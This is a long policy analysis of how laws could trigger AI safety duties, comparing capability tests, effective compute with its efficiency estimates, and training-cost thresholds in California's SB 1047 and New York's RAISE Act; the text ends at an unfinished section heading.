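Forecasts can fail on ordinary hardware too. Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, but neither ever finished. Someone extrapolating from these averages might have expected steady progress. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and it completed the entire attack in most of its runs in a later evaluation. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but finished only twice in ten attempts, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not have given the completion rate. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need more moves than people to solve the games in its own benchmark, but GPT-6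 Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

A developer could also test snapshots of the model during training. This would reveal some abilities early, but it would miss whatever the model learns later, and each round of testing costs money. For duties that begin before training, a capability-based trigger has to rely on a prediction, and the law would have to specify what happens when an honest prediction is wrong.

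### Common thresholds for three dangers

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola and colleagues tried to write capability thresholds that an outsider could check. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each set their own thresholds in their safety policies, with different wording and tests. The researchers looked for a shared minimum that each company could exceed. They made the most progress on hacking and AI research, but could not set a minimum for biological weapons.

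One proposal for hacking is to require extra safeguards for any model whose rate of completing AISI's 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. Each attempt would use the same harness and a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget is fixed because models keep doing better with more tokens. It also suits unfamiliar hardware, since a tester can count the tokens a language model processes on any machine without counting operations.

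"Distinguishable from zero" means that the lower end of the exact confidence interval is above zero. One success is enough for that, no matter how many attempts fail. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completed attack", and its strictness depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds 5% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten attempts and 95% for 59. Anterola and colleagues rightly insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, because a developer that could choose the number would choose a small one.

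The shared floor would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway. Someone would have to enforce a shared floor, and no existing regulator has that job. California penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a common minimum.

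Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm a model could do:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, each with a 50% chance of success and $4 million in damage if it succeeds, for an expected total of $100 billion. It estimates that a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% chance of success, or $12 billion in expected damage. The 60% comes directly from the six successes in ten runs, so using the earlier result of three in ten would have halved the added damage. Multiplying estimated probabilities for each phase of an attack instead gives a success rate of only 8.4%. The paper describes this sevenfold disagreement as unresolved.

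They estimate that public access to the model would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra harm across ten types of attack. They acknowledge that this estimate is weak. They chose most of the inputs themselves to fit a worldwide total of $500 billion, though the true total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they left out the benefits of AI for defenders.

The harm estimate also does little to support the floor. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion in harm a year, mainly by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. That is about fifty times the $1 billion benchmark that Anterola and colleagues borrow from California's definition of catastrophic risk, yet the model would be below the floor. They reply that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures and marks the point at which models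 first became able to carry out a whole attack. That point is a reasonable trigger, but choosing it is a judgement about a turning point, not a measurement of danger.

No single test of biological weapons capability covers the entire process, is still hard enough, and has been repeated by outsiders. Anthropic's trials, which compare experts working with and without the model, come closest. Claude Opus 4 raised experts' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The later Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Researchers can compare their estimates for hacking with records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to allow much comparison. Anterola and colleagues conclude that they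 can describe what a floor would look like but cannot defend a number.

The floor for automated AI research works differently. The worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors, so the test looks at how fast a company's models improve:

rate = (new model's index value − old model's index value) / time between them

A company would cross the floor if its rate of improvement was at least five times the historical trend over at least three months. Anterola and colleagues apply this test to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The model scored about 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 145 about 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the historical trend of 16.4 points a year, which was calculated from two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the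 floor.

This test is easy to verify because it uses public figures and takes a few minutes, but it is also very lenient. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress over a year. The paper treats this as equivalent to a fivefold rate over three months, because both produce an extra year of progress. But a company that kept up a ratio of 2.7 for a year would exceed Anthropic's doubling without ever reaching the shared floor.

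Anterola and colleagues list other limits. A company might improve faster because it bought more chips, not because AI was doing the research. It could also delay a release to lower its apparent rate. The measured rate also depends on the choice of index, at least over short periods. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's version of the index gives 35 points a year and Epoch AI's gives 25. A new company has no previous model to compare with, so a startup whose first model came from a radically better machine could not cross the floor.

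### The burden on small developers

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, argues that relying on capability alone would force every developer to run slow, expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that nobody expects to be dangerous. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford this. The article recommends testing only models above a compute threshold.

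By ARC Prize's figures, one test run of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and the twelve runs with different harnesses and reasoning settings cost about $360,000. The total is about half a percent of Heim and Koessler's $70 million figure for a training run of 10^26 operations. For a startup that spends $100,000 on adapting someone else's model, a single test run at those prices would take between a sixth and a half of the budget. Smaller models are usually cheaper to run, but a law would probably require several tests, and trials with human experts cost extra.

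An inexpensive screening test would spare most of these developers. Epoch AI's curves already convert a model's general capability into the score it should get on each benchmark, so a few simple tests could indicate whether a model has any chance of passing a hard one. Regulators would need to set the screen well below the real threshold to allow for error. A general screen could still miss a model trained specifically for hacking, so it would also have to include a short hacking test.

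Outside evaluators could run the full tests for developers that lack the staff, perhaps at public expense. They would also make the results more credible, as long as they were independent of the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. To support a legal finding, an evaluator would need a right of access and the freedom to publish results the developer disliked.

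The number of tests also depends on how close to the frontier a model must be before the law requires a test. Epoch AI's later table lists 19 models released in June and July 2026. Seventeen scored higher than the best model available a year earlier, so a one-year margin like that of Brundage and colleagues would exempt only two. Those seventeen came from eleven companies, most of them large or well funded, and the table leaves out the many small models that Epoch AI doesn't test. The objection about startups is therefore strong if every model must be tested, but much weaker if only models near the frontier must be. Testing only models within five points of the best one would reduce the list to four, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would exempt Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by less than 0.2 points.

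## What is effective compute, and could a law use it?

Lawmakers who don't want to test every model could keep the operation count and correct it for better software. Effective compute is a correction of this kind. It is the training compute that an older reference method would have needed to reach the same performance, and researchers usually calculate it by multiplying:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

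If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, using methods five times as efficient as the reference method, the model's effective compute is 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler point out that the measure is always relative. A figure means little until someone specifies the reference method and the kind of performance that has to match.

The correction matters because developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 because of what models trained with that much compute could do. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reach the same ability two years later with 10^26 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, 10^26 / 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, would be enough. The first figure is just above the European threshold, and the second is less than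 a third of it. Both are far below the American threshold.

### Estimating the factor

Better methods and bigger training runs tend to arrive together, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's improvement comes from each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separate them with the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They place 179 models on a scale of general capability, on which GPT-4 has a value of 1.60 and GPT-5 a value of 2.65. They then assume that capability depends on training compute in this way:

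capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with more computation when the recipe (the algorithms and data a developer trains with) stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models that share a recipe but differ in size gives k. Only three families had enough public data: Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average slope is 0.168, so ten times as much computation raises capability by about 0.39, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

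With k fixed, they calculate b for the leading models and find that it rises by about 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency factor follows:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is sensitive to k. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Over two years, the equivalent of 10^26 operations would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 in the first case and 2.5 × 10^23 in the second. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to exclude it. Their range across all three families is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

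### How fast does efficiency improve?

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 measuring how well models predicted text from two standard collections. It fitted a formula relating the models' prediction error to their size, the amount of training data and the date. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. The widely quoted figure of a threefold efficiency gain per year comes from this estimate.

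MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a more direct approach. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis takes a fixed score on an index of ten benchmarks and fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The median across score levels is a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average is about 60. The post's overall estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is about 20.

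| Estimate | What it compares | Improvement per year | Range | Operations needed in 2026 to match 10^26 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | error in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | general capability of leading models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | least compute that reaches a given score | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

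At 60 times a year, the last column would fall to 2.8 × 10^22, below the 10^23 operations that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

The MIRI estimate is the least stable of the three. It implies an improvement of about 30,000 times a year at one score level and only about 2 times at the next level up. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said this showed the method was unreliable and blamed two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic forecast that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year. So both sides expected a rate well above three, though they disagreed about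 the method.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Ho and colleagues look mainly at how much better methods help the leading models. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the ability is achievable and can train on text from stronger models. A legislature that wants to keep regulating a fixed level of ability should care about catch-up, because efficient followers can reach that level while staying below a fixed compute threshold. But part of the measured saving is computation that was done earlier and not counted, since a distilled model's total usually leaves out the training of the model it learned from.

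Even when estimates of algorithmic progress agree, the agreement may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three published estimates of about a threefold or fourfold improvement per year and argues that they describe different things. Two are about training, and the third is about the cost of running a model.

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Across the estimates for pre-training, the error bars ran from 1.1× to 300× a year. His own guess was about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he said it could easily change. He also admitted that his 2024 paper had assumed that all companies' software was equally good at any given time, which is clearly false and could push the estimate substantially in either direction.

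A law could still lower its threshold by a fixed factor each year. Developers could know each year's threshold in advance, and a regulator would need no new measurements. But the same schedule would apply to every developer, however quickly its methods had improved. A company with ordinary methods would come under the law with a mediocre model, while one with much better methods could stay below the threshold with a more capable model.

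### Why one factor does not fit every model

Ho and colleagues also assume in their calculation that better methods help small and large training runs equally, though they say they lack the data to test this in detail. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, a design that language researchers used before transformers, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same prediction error. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. It needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes more computation.

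They also removed later improvements from the transformer, such as newer ways of encoding a word's position. This made the model less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tried. Most of the small improvements each saved less than half the computation, and together they saved less than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the gain over a similar period could be as little as 20 times.

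If a regulator measured an efficiency factor of 36 on the largest models and applied it to everyone, a developer that used 3 × 10^24 operations would have an effective compute of 1.1 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26. But if better methods had made runs of that size only 10 times more efficient, the correct figure would be 3 × 10^25, below the threshold. The law would overstate smaller developers' effective compute by counting advances that mostly helped larger ones.

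The choice of reference method can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against dense transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. If a statute required compute to be "adjusted for algorithmic progress" without naming a reference, developers could argue for whichever one suited them.

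These results need some caution because, according to Epoch AI, the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, so the largest was a hundred million times smaller than a run at the American threshold. The results also conflict with earlier statistical work on real models. An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether the benefit of better methods changed with scale and found that the effect was negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, treats the single-factor formula as plainly wrong, and gives an extreme example in which a better algorithm does nothing for a developer until the developer has enough computation to exploit it. Experiments this small hardly settle the question, but a law that applied one factor to every model would rely on an assumption that researchers now seriously doubt.

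Better training data complicates the factor further. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and text collections from a 2019 set of about nine billion tokens to a newer, much larger and carefully filtered one. The changes in data contributed more than the changes in design. A legal reference method would therefore have to specify a data set as well as an algorithm, and officials would have to keep that data set available for as long as the law used it.

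### Reasoning training and time to think

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Other stages of training have since become much more important. In reasoning training, a developer has the model work through problems step by step and rewards it for good results. OpenAI's o1, which had this training, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The article's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same amount of computation for more pre-training would have barely changed the score.

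A FLOP count includes reasoning training, at least under the European and Californian rules, but gives each operation the same weight. Reasoning training that adds only 10% to the total can therefore produce a large increase in ability. Its share of the total could also grow as companies spend more on it. In 2025, the computation used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, a pace that would soon make it the largest part of the total.

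GPT-5 shows that a model's training FLOP count can diverge from its ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published either total. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the leading models. If Epoch AI is right about the compute, a threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable GPT-5.

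Effective compute would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 if the regulator calculated it from performance instead of simply applying a yearly factor. With the average slope of 0.168, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed e^(0.56 / 0.168), or about 28 times as much computation as GPT-4.5 to match GPT-5. The slope from Llama 2 gives a multiple of 16, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives one of over 100.

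Models can also improve after training has finished. A reasoning model usually does better if the user lets it generate more intermediate steps before it answers. This computation happens on each request, so it isn't counted in the training total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the index MIRI used when it could reason first, and 41 when it could not. Better tools have a similar effect.

New hardware may make training compute a less reliable measure of a model's capability even before developers use that hardware for training. Developers are likely to run models on analog chips well before they train on them. If these chips made running a model much cheaper, users could have an existing model reason for ten times as long before answering. The model would become more capable in use, but its training compute would stay the same because it had already been trained on GPUs.

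### Can it work without an operation count?

The usual definition of effective compute does not solve the hardware problem, because it multiplies a count of operations by an efficiency factor, such as six, to account for better software. A model trained on an analog array may have no such count. If a court counted the array's work as zero operations, the model's effective compute would also be zero, however good the algorithm.

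A law could avoid this by defining effective compute entirely by performance, as the computation that a published reference recipe would need on ordinary digital chips to match the model. The regulator would carry out four steps:

1. Publish a recipe, including the model design, the training data and the rule for making the model larger.
2. Train a series of models of increasing size with this recipe on GPUs, counting the operations.
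3. Test them all in the same way and fit a curve that relates operations to performance.
4. Test the new model and read its effective compute from the curve.

Only the reference models need an operation count, and they run on chips for which the count is well defined, so the new model could be trained on any machine. The equivalence clause deleted from California's SB 1047 was based on the same idea, but it didn't specify a recipe, so developers would have had to imagine the reference model.

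The weak point is the last step. Suppose a reference model trained with 10^25 operations has a capability of 1.6 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, and a model from an analog machine has a capability of 2.0. Its effective compute is then:

10^25 × e^((2.0 − 1.6) / k)

The result depends on which recipe supplied the slope.

| Reference family | Slope k | Effective compute at capability 2.0 | Effective compute at capability 1.9 |
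|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 7.4 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| average of three families | 0.168 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

With a threshold of 10^26, the analog model would be exempt under the Llama 2 recipe and covered under the other two. Naming one recipe in the law would fix the slope, but the performance test would still have errors, which the exponential magnifies. With the average slope, an error of 0.1 in measured capability changes the effective compute by a factor of 1.8. To match the 30% accuracy that the European Commission expects of a FLOP estimate, a tester would have to measure capability to within about 0.044, which is roughly a month of progress by the leading models. The benchmark problems that affect capability-based triggers make that precision unlikely.

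Building the curve would also cost about $8 million in chips, at Heim and Koessler's prices, for a series of four runs from 10^22 to 10^25 operations. Extending it to 10^26 would cost another $70 million. A regulator could avoid this expense by using an existing family of models whose parameters anyone can download and test. Llama 3.1 extends to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, but Ho and colleagues distrust its slope, and nobody outside Meta can add a larger model to the family without the training data.

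The regulator would have to extrapolate for any model more capable than the largest reference model. On some tasks, an old training recipe may level off, so that no realistic amount of computation would let it match a new model. For example, a recipe from before reasoning training might never solve the hardest mathematics problems. The new model's effective compute on those problems would then be infinite or undefined. This would be harmless if the regulator only needed to know whether the model exceeded the threshold, but the number itself would be useless.

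A law could more simply set its threshold as a level of performance, because once the recipe and the test are fixed, every value of effective compute corresponds to one such level. In the example with the average slope, 10^26 operations correspond to a capability of about 1.99. The legislature could write 1.99 into the law and cover the same models without the conversion. Converting to effective compute adds no information about the model, but it has political and drafting advantages. It keeps the familiar unit, so one threshold could apply to both GPUs and analog machines, and it relates the threshold to a size of training run that lawmakers have already debated.

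### How AI companies used the measure

Three companies used effective compute in their early safety policies to decide when to retest a model. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set the interval at every doubling, and Google DeepMind said in its May 2024 framework that it aimed to evaluate after every sixfold increase.

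The table converts these multiples into time, on the assumption that actual training compute grows fourfold a year, the trend Heim and Koessler report, and that efficiency improves either threefold or sixfold a year on top of that.

| Company | Test after an increase of | Interval if efficiency triples each year | Interval if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
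| Anthropic | 4 times | 6.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 8.7 months | 6.8 months |

Doubling the efficiency factor makes Anthropic's next test due about six weeks earlier. A company can tolerate that error when planning its own evaluations, especially if it also tests before each release. In a statute, the same uncertainty would determine whether a developer had any duties at all. A company also knows its own training methods, can run small experiments to measure the gain from each change, and compares its new models with its earlier ones. A regulator would have to compare models from companies that use different methods and keep them secret. The multiples were not comparable across companies either, because each company could choose its own performance measure.

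The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced them with broader wording about regular testing and significant increases in capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with a section on the reports' scope and timing. A legislature could therefore no longer claim to be adopting a settled industry practice, although these changes do not prove that the measure failed, since a company can change its testing schedule without giving reasons.

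### Do the objections to legal use still hold?

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators not use effective compute, mainly because it is hard to measure, although they called it highly promising and wanted more research. Only a few studies of efficiency existed at the time, and researchers had not agreed on which kind of performance to compare or when to test the model. There are more studies now, but their estimates vary more widely. Gundlach and colleagues have also raised a problem that better data alone will not solve, because the efficiency gain itself depends on the size of the training run and the reference method.

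Researchers have made more progress on choosing a performance measure. Heim and Koessler hoped for a standard basket of benchmarks that could serve as AI's equivalent of GDP per capita. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes close to that. Ho and colleagues published their code, and fitting the model usually takes a few seconds at most, so an agency could repeat the calculation without a large technical staff. Keeping the basket up to date and deciding how much reasoning time to allow during the tests would take much more work.

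A technical measure such as prediction error would be more stable than a basket of benchmarks and harder to manipulate, but benchmarks are closer to the abilities lawmakers worry about. Heim and Koessler warn that effective compute based on a technical measure would indicate little more about risk than training compute does, while appearing to indicate more. It would also miss much of the benefit of reasoning training, which improves how a model solves problems more than how well it predicts ordinary text.

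Their objection about secrecy depends on how effective compute is defined. If a developer publishes both its actual and its effective compute, competitors can divide one by the other and learn how efficient its methods are. If effective compute is defined by a model's performance, the developer need not disclose its training compute, algorithm or hardware, because an outside tester needs only access to the model. This would be an advantage for a company with a new kind of machine, which may have more to keep secret than most.

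Effective compute has the same timing problem as a capability score. It can be measured only once there is a model to test, so it cannot trigger duties that start before training, such as early notification.

Regulators can still use effective compute to revise an ordinary FLOP threshold. Under the AI Act, the European Commission already has to consider algorithmic improvements when it amends the 10^25 threshold, which is hard to do without some estimate of how efficiency has changed. Officials would study the evidence and publish a new number, and developers would count operations as before, so nobody would have to calculate each model's effective compute. If officials made a mistake, the threshold would be too high or too low for everyone until the next review, but each developer would still know whether its models exceeded it.

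Heim and Koessler argue that the efficiency rate is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may learn to cope with models of a given ability and defenders may gain as much from them as attackers do. If the Commission had lowered its threshold by the full factor of three a year since August 2024, it would now be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's estimates, a training run of that size costs less than $1 million in chips, so the law would reach many startups and some universities.

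## Would the cost of training be a better trigger?

Lawmakers can apply a threshold in dollars to any machine without defining what counts as an operation. The legislatures of California and New York have passed bills with a training-cost threshold. Neither threshold is law today, but the bills show what a developer would have to calculate.

### Two bills with a cost test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its developer used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", so a discount or a cheap in-house data center did not lower the calculated cost.

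The bill set lower thresholds for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. Fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million but took fewer operations created a "derivative", for which the original developer kept some duties. Read literally, the definitions left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although removing a model's safeguards can cost far less.

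The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the same two main figures, but it priced only the "final training run" and used published US cloud prices. It also counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Because the "e.g." makes these two types of operation only examples, a court could more easily have applied this wording to an unfamiliar machine.

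Under a separate clause in New York's act, a model distilled from one that met the main test also counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million, however few operations it took. The clause could therefore cover distilled models that a FLOP threshold would miss. But the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on computing power for each model it distilled from someone else's would have had no duties until its 17th. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already regulated.

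Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the 10^26 figure but has no cost test and no distillation clause. It measures compute in "integer or floating-point operations", without the "e.g." A large developer is now one with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as narrowing the group that has additional obligations.

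| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
| Cost of computing power | more than $100 million | more than $100 million, final run only | no test |
| Models made from a covered model | fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | distilled for more than $5 million | no cost test |
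| Large developer | no separate class | more than $100 million spent on training frontier models | more than $500 million in annual revenue |

### Converting operations into dollars

Cloud companies charge for each hour that a customer uses a chip, not for each operation. To forecast the cost of a training run, a developer therefore needs to know how fast the chips will work:

training cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

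Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the H100's peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. The table shows the cost of the same run at different hourly prices and speeds.

| Price per chip-hour | 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second | 4 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
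| $1 | $139 million | $69 million | $46 million |
| $2 | $278 million | $139 million | $93 million |
| $3 | $417 million | $208 million | $139 million |

At $2 per chip-hour, a developer whose engineers keep the chips busy could train the model for $93 million and stay below the threshold. A less skilled competitor would spend $278 million training an identical model and come under the law.

Heim and Koessler give a cost of $70 million for the same run. They assume a rental price of $1.80, which is close to $2, so most of the difference must come from the speed of the chips. Their figure implies that each chip performs about 7.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 72% of the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. That is above the range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give for language models, so $139 million is probably more realistic. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a developer could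 perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 applied, so the cost test would have raised the bill's compute threshold by about 40%.

### Budgets, invoices and small developers

A developer has to secure funding for a large training run before it starts, so it has a cost estimate before it can know the model's capability. Both bills also used prices from the start of training, so later changes in the market could not bring a model under the law. Going over budget during a run still could, which would have been awkward in California, where some duties applied before training began.

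The cost of a training run is in one respect easier to check afterwards than its FLOP count, because an auditor can multiply the chip-hours on a cloud invoice by the market price without knowing how busy the chips were. Accountants also have long experience with invoices.

SB 1047 would have given the state another source of evidence. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. But the requirement applied only to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A developer using 10,000 of these chips could reach 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months, and the operator would not have had to keep any records. The definition also counted integer or floating-point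 operations, so it would have been hard to apply to an analog cluster.

A cost test's main political attraction is that it spares small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests adding a cost test to a compute threshold to keep small developers out of scope as chips become cheaper. A startup can tell immediately that it has spent less than $100 million. Brundage and colleagues count spending among the cruder measures that can be more predictable for companies than a capability test.

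### What belongs in the cost

An auditor can verify a cost only if the law specifies which expenses to include. The best-known example is the figure of about $5.6 million in DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024), which is based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek wrote that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of data, yet many people took it as the cost of creating the model. Buying the cluster's 2,048 chips, rather than renting them, would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each.

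By the rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the main thresholds in both bills. Under New York's distillation clause, a cost figure like this could be sensitive to small changes in the hourly price. If V3 had been a distilled model under the 2025 act, a difference of five cents an hour would have decided whether it was a frontier model, since its cost would have been $5.02 million at $1.80 an hour and $4.88 million at $1.75.

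Published cost estimates for American models often include more than DeepSeek's figure does. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and researchers put Google's Gemini Ultra's development cost at $70 million to $290 million. The article also implies that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $28 million at the prices used above. OpenAI probably paid more for computing because it trained GPT-4 before H100s were widely available, but much of the gap may come from what each figure includes. Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with Altman's $100 million therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek was almost twenty times as efficient.

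If a developer owns its chips, the calculated cost of training depends heavily on depreciation, the accounting method that spreads the chips' purchase price over the years they are in use. The table shows the cost of one run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips bought for $30,000 each. It excludes electricity, buildings and networking, and is calculated as if the chips were always in use.

| How the developer values its chips | Cost of the run |
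|---|---|
| full purchase price | $300 million |
| cloud rent at $2 an hour | $139 million |
| depreciation over three years | $79 million |
| depreciation over six years | $40 million |

All four figures are for the same chips doing the same work. Both bills avoided this problem by requiring every developer to calculate cost at the market price of cloud computing. That also stops a developer from lowering its reported cost with a discount from a cloud company in the same corporate group.

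New York's phrase "final training run" is more open to abuse. It lets a developer leave out failed runs, which is reasonable because they add nothing to the finished model. But developers save snapshots during training and sometimes restart from one. A developer that stopped a $139 million run nine tenths of the way through and then resumed it could argue that the final run cost only $14 million. The law would need to count the earlier training a run builds on. It would also need to specify whether reinforcement learning after pre-training is part of the run, as California's current law does for its FLOP count.

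Costs shared between models are harder to assign. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the V3 base model and used outputs from R1 models in V3's later training. An accountant could assign the cost of the base model to V3, count it in full for both models, or split it between them. A company that pays $50 million for a data set and uses it in five models faces the same choice. There is no single correct division, and a developer near the threshold would choose the division that helped it most.

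Both bills left out salaries and data, which makes the cost easier to audit. But those expenses are large. Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that research staff accounted for roughly 30% to 50% of the cost of developing several leading models. They also don't fall when a new chip makes computation cheaper. Suppose a model needs $139 million of computing power and $100 million of staff time and data. On hardware that cuts the computing bill to a hundredth, the total would still be about $101 million, just above the threshold. A broad definition of cost would therefore cope better with new hardware, but the auditor would have to decide which engineers worked on which model. (A test based on the company's total research spending would avoid dividing the costs.)

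### The price of a machine that nobody rents out

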